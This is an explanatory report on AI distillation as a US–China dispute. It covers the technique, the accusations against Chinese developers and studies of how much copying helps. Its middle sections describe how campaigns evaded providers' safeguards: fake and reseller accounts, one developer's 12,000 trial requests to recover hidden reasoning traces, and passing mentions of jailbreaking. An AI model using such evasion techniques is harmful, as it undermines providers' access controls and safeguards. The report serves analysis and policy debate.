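# AI capabilities gained by copying: whether they are a national-security issue, and who should govern them

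## What distillation is and how it became a dispute between states

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs, usually the stronger of the two, is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. Developers have used the technique for about a decade, often to turn a large, expensive model into a smaller one that costs less to run. Since early 2025, the United States and China have also been in dispute over it. American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers distil American models without permission, on an industrial scale, and that this endangers national security. Some AI researchers, and at least one employee of an accused company, reject the accusation or the language Washington uses to make it.

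### Teacher and student

The term "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. It originally had a narrow meaning, which was training a "student" model to match the full set of probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible answers. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "The capital of France is", a teacher LLM might give "Paris" 97 per cent and spread the rest over thousands of other words. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) is the student's, training reduces the sum −Σ p(w) log q(w), which is lowest when the two agree on every word. The student also learns from the probabilities of wrong answers. If the teacher gives "Lyon" a higher probability than "banana", for example, the student learns some geography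 beyond the name of the capital.

A customer who pays to use a company's model sees the word "Paris" and little or nothing of the numbers behind it. The strict method therefore does not work on the models that American companies sell, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* People now use "distillation" more loosely to mean sending the teacher prompts, collecting its written answers and training the student to predict them. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" describes this better. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary by Sokhansanj (2026), also applies the term to using a strong model to grade a weaker one's work.

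How much a distiller can see depends on who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) keep the weights of their leading models private. Outside software reaches these closed models through an application programming interface (API), a paid service that receives prompts and returns answers. Developers of open-weight models, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer who downloads an open-weight teacher can read every probability it computes, and so can use the 2015 method.

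A student can learn from a teacher's answers at several points in its training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, divides that training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across much of the public internet. Post-training then makes the model useful. One part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is trained further to reproduce example answers, and a stronger model is an obvious source of these. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. A teacher helps less directly with RL because the student has to make its own attempts, but the teacher can still write the tasks or grade the results.

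Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. A trace is good training material because it shows the method as well as the result, so many American developers hide their models' traces.

### Theft of weights, ordinary distillation, unauthorised distillation

People who debate distillation in public often conflate acts that have little in common. The simplest is the theft of a model's weights, in which a hacker or disloyal employee copies the files and then has the complete model, ready to run.

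A distiller never gets the model's weights. The model remains a black box to the distiller, as Sokhansanj explains. The distiller collects a large amount of text from it, and needs a decent student model, computing power and some skill to turn that text into an ability. Lambert writes in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. CNAS is far more alarmed than either writer but agrees about how distillation works. It worries that the defences American companies have spent heavily on to guard their weights don't stop distillation.

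Ordinary distillation uses a developer's own model, or somebody else's with permission. Anthropic, one of the main complainants, wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that frontier developers, those with the most capable models, routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator and published the weights of the smaller versions. OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom models by distillation. A distilled model need not be weaker than its source. Lambert thinks that Claude Sonnet, the mid-sized model in Anthropic's range, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus in good part because Anthropic had distilled it well from unfinished versions of Opus.

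Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or gets around its limits on access, and these two violations differ considerably in seriousness. Providers' terms have for years barred customers from using a model's answers to build a competitor, and anyone with an account can break that rule. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and builders of open models worried about the rule until 2024, when the worry died down; no provider had acted against any of the smaller ones.

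Getting around an access limit usually takes deceit. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers in bulk has to find a reseller or use false accounts. In 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of both breaching its terms and evading its access limits. An American rival with a paid account in its own name could only breach the terms.

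### How common the practice is

The best-known admission of distillation by a Western developer came on 30 April 2026, when Elon Musk was cross-examined in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's AI company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," and added that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, according to press accounts that TechRound collected. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) described the practice as common in the industry but less and less accepted.

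Musk had a reason to make the practice sound universal, since otherwise he would have looked like a lone offender. But there is no real disagreement about the technique in general. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate in the same document in which it accuses others of abusing it. Lambert, who builds open models and fears the consequences of such accusations, describes synthetic data as arguably the most useful method a researcher has for improving a model day to day. Evidence that rival companies distil one another's models is thinner, because companies seldom disclose it outside legal proceedings. Unless OpenAI had given permission, xAI broke the same kind of contract term that Chinese developers are accused of breaking.

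Much of the practice in China is documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported that Chinese organisations were finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Western developers also learn from Chinese models, and lawfully. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers, and that they may be easier to distil from because anyone can modify them. For example, the training recipe for Olmo 3, an American open model from the Allen Institute, drew on OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of worked reasoning examples. The academics who compiled it generated the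 examples with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released under a permissive licence, so they didn't need false accounts to use it.

Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. This is not distillation, because a developer who has a model's published weights doesn't need to imitate it, but it weakens the claim that AI capabilities flow only from the United States to China.

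Distillation is even harder to trace when it passes through a chain of models. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled from an American model, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that developer's model. American developers can be part of the chain too. If one distils from a Chinese open-weight model, its own model may pick up traces of Claude indirectly, and the developer may have no way to tell.

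### Attack, theft, adversary

Terminology has become part of the dispute because each popular term implies a remedy. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attacks", which Lambert, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, calls horrible. He accepts that some Chinese developers hack APIs or jailbreak them (trick a model past its restrictions), and he wants that stopped. But he fears that people will come to associate the term with all distillation, including the kind that universities and small companies depend on.

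The vocabulary has already shaped how officials classify distillation. When American security agencies described the Chinese campaigns in September 2026, they classified them under MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) interpreted the choice as a sign that the government wanted the campaigns to be seen as hostile activity rather than a business dispute.

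Some American officials go further and call the copying theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of stealing proprietary American technology, and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it a heist. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts answered that no copyright covers a model's output. Sokhansanj objects more generally that if every breach of a provider's terms counts as theft, the idea has no limit. A government that believes it is fighting theft will be inclined to give companies property rights in their models' answers, which would bind American developers of open models as much as Chinese ones. Sokhansanj would rather governments treat the problem as fraud and go after false accounts. This argument holds even if the copying does serious harm,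 because it concerns which conduct to target.

The White House prefers the term "adversarial distillation", which CNAS defines as the large-scale extraction of abilities through unauthorised access to American systems, in order to develop models for a foreign adversary or for anyone under an adversary's jurisdiction. The definition therefore covers a private Chinese start-up with no government customers but not xAI, even if both did the same thing. That may be a sensible distinction for a foreign-policy document, but it presupposes that the distiller's nationality turns a breach of access rules into a threat, which needs an argument.

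Officials don't object to ordinary distillation, at least in their formal papers. Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. The September advisory, quoted in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), describes the technique as legitimate and useful but calls the Chinese companies' use of it "malicious".

From here on, this report uses "unauthorised distillation" outside quotations, because it is the plainest of the available names. The term is still slanted, since what counts as unauthorised depends on the provider's rules, and a provider can write more or less whatever rules it likes. But it leaves open whether breaking those rules harms anyone besides the provider.

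### From a company's suspicion to a federal rule

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose quality surprised the industry, and OpenAI accused the company of extracting hidden reasoning traces from its API. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was continuing by new and disguised methods, as Defense One (2026) reported, and Anthropic publicly made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 23 April Kratsios blamed mostly China-based actors for "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memorandum to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. On 22 July Moonshot was accused of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for its new model Kimi K3. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity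 and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. On 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule restricts remote use of chips but not access to the outputs of American models.

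Since the first of these events, it has been unsettled whether this kind of copying is a national-security matter and who should deal with it. These are separate questions. Even if copied abilities endanger security, the companies' own fraud teams might be the best people to stop the copying. A government might also need to act when the harm is purely commercial, because an American company has little power over a competitor in Beijing.

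## How abilities are copied through paid access

A customer with an API account can send prompts to a model and get text back. Using that text to improve another model takes five steps: choosing the prompts, collecting the answers, discarding the bad ones, training the other model on the rest and testing the result.

In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek's R1 set off the dispute, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described doing this. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and translated them with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Reuters found their paper in a document review published by AsiaOne. The largest campaigns that American companies complain about follow much the same steps, with thousands of times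 as many answers.

### Choosing, collecting and filtering

The prompts largely determine what the student model can learn. In the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, Moonshot's prompts concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools, while MiniMax's were nearly all about coding and tool use. A developer can take prompts from published problem sets, have a model write them, or use its own customers' requests, which are useful because they reflect work people want done.

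According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the electronics company Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one MiMo model partly to gather such sessions, because most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but also with Xiaomi running an ordinary promotion and later finding a use for the data.

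Collecting the answers mostly takes access and money. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is that a team pays for an expensive query once and can then train on a good answer as often as it likes.

Filtering takes more effort than one might expect because, as Lambert noted, some teacher outputs make a student worse, and a developer has to find and remove them. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but a person or a model has to judge an essay or a chain of reasoning. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, also used Claude for this work. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already extracted from Claude.

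After training, the developer tests the student on new problems and collects more examples from the teacher wherever the student does badly. The developer may also collect more when a better teacher is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### What the student is trained to match

The limits of paid access are easiest to see in the mathematics. Suppose the teacher answers a prompt with the words y₁, y₂ and so on, and let cₜ stand for everything before word t, that is, the prompt plus the answer so far. As before, p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. The method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean adjusts the student to reduce

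L₁ = −Σₜ Σ_w p(w | cₜ) log q(w | cₜ)

The inner sum covers the model's whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of words and word fragments, at every position in the answer. The 2015 paper also flattened the teacher's probabilities before computing this sum. A model gives each word a raw score z_w and converts it to a probability proportional to exp(z_w / T), where T is called the temperature. Raising T above 1 gives unlikely words a larger share, so the student learns more from them. A developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary to use this method.

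An API normally returns only the words that the model picked. Some providers add the probabilities of the few likeliest candidates, which is still far short of the whole vocabulary. The customer therefore has to reduce something simpler:

L₂ = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

L₂ is small when the student gives a high probability to each word the teacher wrote. Minimizing L₂ is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with a model's answers in place of a person's.

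The two formulas are closely related. If the teacher draws each word at random according to p, the average of −log q(yₜ | cₜ) over many draws approaches the inner sum in L₁, but this takes much more text. A developer with the weights can read off in one pass that the teacher gives "Lyon" a probability of, say, one in a thousand. A customer would need thousands of answers to the same prompt to estimate that figure. Collecting more answers can partly make up for the missing probabilities, though few developers would pay for this, because they mostly want good answers rather than a faithful copy of the teacher's probabilities.

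### Grades and reasoning traces

A student model trained only on answers that the teacher wrote gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes partway through a problem, and training on more of the teacher's text does not fully fix this. One remedy is for the student to write its own attempts and for the teacher to assess them. Alibaba tried both methods with its Qwen3 models. A small model trained on a larger one's answers scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Further training on its own attempts, with the larger model as a guide, raised the score to 74.4 per cent.

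Alibaba owned both models, so it could compare their probabilities word by word. A customer of a closed model can only ask it to grade the student's answers. The developer can then use the grade for answer y to prompt x as the reward r(x, y) in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the student to raise its average reward, Σ_y q(y | x) r(x, y), where q(y | x) is the student's probability of giving that answer. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude this way, having it grade answers against a rubric.

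Anthropic says that before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model, the company's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable, which had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse, but gave up.

Reasoning traces are the most sought-after material. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, but says several Chinese developers found ways to recover the original. One of them, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests to test different approaches. Nearly all the approaches failed, and the developer then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

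A developer can also train a student model without the original reasoning. In the February campaigns, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. These steps may differ from the ones that produced the answer, but the student can learn from any sound chain of steps.

### What the companies have counted

Most of the figures in circulation come from Anthropic. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers in a February memo to the House select committee, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). Google published a report on distillation early in 2026. In written testimony for the same committee's 16 April hearing, Mahmood named Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese developers.

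Anthropic has given its counts in three documents: the February post, a letter about Alibaba to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, and the September threat report. Reuters saw the letter, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* summarised it. An exchange is one request and the reply to it.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
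| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | 150,000 | February post |
| Moonshot | up to February 2026 | 3.4 million | February post |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | 13 million | February post |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | letter to senators |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | September report |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | September report |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | September report |
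| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | September report |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 0.4 million | September report |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts in total, and the campaign described in the letter used about 25,000. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, though Anthropic does not state this total. Adding the letter's 28.8 million could count some exchanges twice, because the two periods for Alibaba overlap by five weeks.

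On these figures, DeepSeek was sending about 860,000 requests a day in July, enough to match the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February in little more than four hours. Some of the increase may have come from Anthropic becoming better at recognising the traffic, and the published figures do not separate this from actual growth.

Not all of the 190 million exchanges were used as training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems on which it develops its own models. Moonshot used part of its traffic to serve customers. According to Anthropic, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Kimi users to Claude over one ten-day period and passed off the replies as Kimi's, while saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did the same with selected users. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*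 (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, rightly distinguishes forwarding from distillation. A distilled model can answer without the American model once its training is over, whereas a company that forwards requests still depends on the American model for every reply.

Forwarding had the side effect of exposing sensitive data. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and Moonshot forwarded it to Anthropic in San Francisco. DeepSeek likewise forwarded live credentials for a Russian government database.

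Anthropic evidently saw the content of these requests as well as their number, so its accusations don't rest on volume alone. In February it said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched technical records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence is respectable if Anthropic describes it accurately. But Anthropic holds the logs, and outsiders cannot check its counts or attributions from what it has published. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the findings to argue for tighter export controls.

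The accused companies have said very little in reply. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three developers named in February (*Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*). Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Moonshot declined to comment on that month's report, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry that Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to 林. This is not an admission, but it means that nobody outside Anthropic has seen a detailed rebuttal tested against a detailed charge.

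### Twenty-six requests a day

A company could miss tens of millions of requests from a competitor if they were spread across enough accounts. According to the letter about Alibaba, the campaign made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in 45 days, which averages about 26 a day for each account. An office worker who often uses chatbots might send as many, and a programmer whose coding tool makes a new request at every step could send more than that within an hour.

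The average somewhat understates how many requests each active account sent per day, because it treats all 25,000 accounts as active throughout, whereas providers ban accounts and distillers replace them. Anthropic says Alibaba's operation, at its peak, sent nearly 3 million requests in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 each. That is heavy use for a person, though not for a busy piece of software. Moonshot's forwarded requests went through 5,380 accounts and averaged fewer than six a day per account.

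The content of one request is no more revealing. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, instructing the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. American officials rely on the same kind of pattern. SecureWorld reports that their September advisory describes thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

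Much of this traffic passes through access resellers, which American officials and Anthropic call "transfer stations". They sell access to American models in places where the providers do not offer it, and their customers include ordinary users as well as AI developers. They run large numbers of accounts, many opened with false identities or stolen payment details. One network that Anthropic described in February had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Different companies may also share accounts, which makes it harder to tell who sent each request. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in a pool of accounts that it had linked to Alibaba.

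Some resellers also keep copies of the prompts and answers that pass through them and sell these transcripts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. That service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect training data. A developer that buys transcripts can train on a closed model's answers without sending it a prompt, and a provider watching for suspicious prompts would see only those from the reseller's ordinary customers.

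### The September advisory

The US government made its own accusations on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai developer that does not appear in Anthropic's disclosures. They wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also judged distillation to be the core of the companies' development strategy.

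The advisory is more specific than earlier official statements. It lists the American models each company used and what the company wanted from them. For example, StepFun used several versions of Claude and GPT-5 to improve the coding ability of its Step 4 model, and Alibaba sought abilities including software engineering and customer-service dialogue.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek published during 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside their dates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published under a permissive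 licence, so Moonshot could have downloaded and distilled it without an account. These may be slips in compiling a long list, but they are a reason not to treat every entry as an established case of unauthorised distillation.

The claim about Kimi K3, the best-known accusation involving Fable, has weaker public support. Kratsios made it in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Researchers responded that evidence was lacking, according to Shen. The agencies repeated the allegation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Two days later Anthropic published its threat report, which covers activity up to August and describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Opus, a different model. The report mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos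 models, and the only company it describes as having tried Fable is Zhipu. Anthropic has the best view of Fable's traffic and has not publicly confirmed the accusation so far, though the agencies may well have information that Anthropic lacks or has chosen not to publish.

It is also unclear how far the government's evidence is independent of the companies'. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. The White House memorandum in April referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had put the number at about 24,000. If the officials were working from Anthropic's figures, their agreement with Anthropic adds little evidence.

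None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations against them groundless.

### What Chinese researchers have published

The Reuters review is valuable because its evidence comes from Chinese sources. Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong paper, the reporters found one from April 2025 in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. The researchers refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a paper from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several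 AI agents on a programming problem, and used the plans to train a smaller model to write such plans itself. Reuters also found Chinese companies developing software to automate the work and specialists preparing the training material. According to AsiaOne, government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not instruct anyone to distil American models.

These papers establish beyond reasonable doubt that the basic practice occurs at Alibaba as well as in the universities. They do not settle the more serious charges of false accounts and enormous volumes, which still rest on the word of Anthropic and the American government. The projects that Reuters describes used OpenAI's models rather than Claude, and the one with a published count involved 10,750 examples, compared with the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The researchers also published their methods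 under their own names, which suggests they were not trying to hide their work. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

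## How much of the Chinese catch-up comes from copying

Proof that Chinese companies distil American models does not show how much the copying has helped them. If they could have built nearly the same models without Claude or GPT, stopping the copying would do little for American security, however many fake accounts they used.

The US government thinks copying accounts for most of the Chinese catch-up. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development and say it has made that development much faster and cheaper. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic had said in July that Chinese rivals were closing in fast through distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic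 calls for extending lead*.

The agencies infer how important distillation is from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because a company will put effort into anything cheap that helps a bit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot would distil Claude even if it gained only a little.

A better argument starts from computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese models have still stayed within months of the best American ones, so something other than spending on computing must be helping them keep up.

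The gap has not narrowed much. Mowshowitz puts DeepSeek roughly eight months behind when it released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in July 2026, and at least four. On a preliminary estimate, K3's score on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The main question is how Chinese developers kept pace with richer rivals, and copying outputs is only one possible explanation. They can also copy ideas. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power. Limiting access to o1 could not have kept them from learning that such a model was possible.

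Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the catch-up, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Three outside writers, Lambert, Kevin Xu and Beren Millidge, argue the same at more length. Xu writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of China's leading AI developers in 2026. Millidge is a researcher at the AI company Zyphra and says that it distils too.

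### What a teacher adds to training

Lambert thinks distillation matters most in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and in mid-training, a late part of pre-training that uses selected material. The teacher's worked solutions give the student habits of reasoning that later training can build on. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because a student that learns to predict Claude's text picks up the name along with the reasoning. A model's use of the name is decent evidence that Claude's text was in its training data, but it doesn't show how much the model gained from that text.

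Reinforcement learning comes next, and there the student has to work from its own attempts. It can learn from them only if some succeed. If a student solves a problem with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A student that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If the teacher's examples first raise its success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 81 per cent. Researchers call such examples a cold start, and the student can then improve without the teacher.

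Millidge argues that the large gains come from this later stage, and that text from a teacher model does not remove the obstacles there, which are finding varied tasks, building graders that the model cannot fool, and running the whole system efficiently. Lambert adds in Interconnects that generating the student's attempts takes most of the compute in RL. He thinks using Fable to grade those attempts throughout RL would be unaffordable and would not help much anyway.

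A developer can even skip the cold start by letting the student make many attempts and training it on the correct ones. Millidge concedes that this is inefficient. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each usable example takes about a thousand attempts, and Chinese developers lack computing power. Lambert accordingly describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. So even on the sceptics' account of the mechanism, a teacher is more valuable to a Chinese developer than to an American one with chips to spare.

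DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 describes a sister model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pre-training to RL without any worked examples. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, but it scored 71.0 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. This training did not completely exclude copying, because DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not included them deliberately.

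A more recent case is Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Do your capabilities homework* describes as roughly frontier-level and trained without distillation. Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its data, since the internet is now full of them. If that is right, every new model is trained partly on the output of older ones, and nobody can observe a Chinese developer working without that help.

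Xu thinks independent Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distil because they are desperate for good data, while Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on their other businesses. American developers buy worked examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay experts to write them. Xu found no comparable industry in China, and one research team told him that the local vendors it had tried were a waste of time. Anthropic had publicly caught only independent companies when he wrote, which he took as support for his view. It has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi, and the campaign it attributes to Alibaba is the largest it has counted.

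That part of Xu's argument is therefore out of date, but the rest does not depend on it. Selling training data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so he expects Chinese vendors to appear if there is demand. He thinks a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback. Millidge, too, sees no shortage of Chinese experts who could write the examples, and says developers prefer models because people are slow and expensive.

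The agencies and the sceptics may disagree less than they appear to. The agencies describe how these companies work now, while Xu and Millidge ask how the companies would manage without distillation. Distillation could be central to a company's method today and still be replaceable within a year.

### Experiments on students

The first well-known experiment gave the sceptics good reason for doubt. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly learned its style. On tests of knowledge and skill, they had barely improved except on tasks that the training examples covered well. However, the open models were weak, and ChatGPT did not write long reasoning traces at the time.

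Later results look very different. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected reasoning traces from a Google model and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on just 1,000 of them. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and to 56.7 per cent when they also made it generate longer reasoning. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave only 36.7 per cent.

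DeepSeek's R1 paper has the most useful comparison because it tests distillation and reinforcement learning (RL) on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek trained one copy with large-scale RL and another only with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. Epoch AI states in a footnote that the distilled models had access to R1's probabilities, but the paper describes training on ordinary text, so the result is relevant to what a paying customer could do.

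| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion Qwen, own RL | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| 32-billion Qwen, R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 1.5-billion Qwen, R1's examples | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The distilled copy won easily. This is evidence against the view that RL supplies nearly all of the ability, at least in small models. Yue and colleagues (2025) add to that evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, RL-trained models beat the base models they came from, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and solved more problems. RL seemed to have made the models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. A distilled model, by contrast, solved problems that its base model did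 not. Researchers at Nvidia reported later in 2025 that much longer RL did produce new abilities, so the question is open.

None of these experiments used a student as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek thought that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A student nearly as good as its teacher has less to gain from copying than a small student learning from a huge model, and more of the remaining work is the kind that Millidge describes.

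The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha and colleagues compared teachers in controlled experiments and found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. Lambert reports that open developers have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest teachers. If this holds for larger students, access to the newest closed American model is worth less than its test scores suggest.

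Lambert makes an exception for fields that are new to the student model. He gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A set of answers from a frontier model could get a Chinese developer started quickly there.

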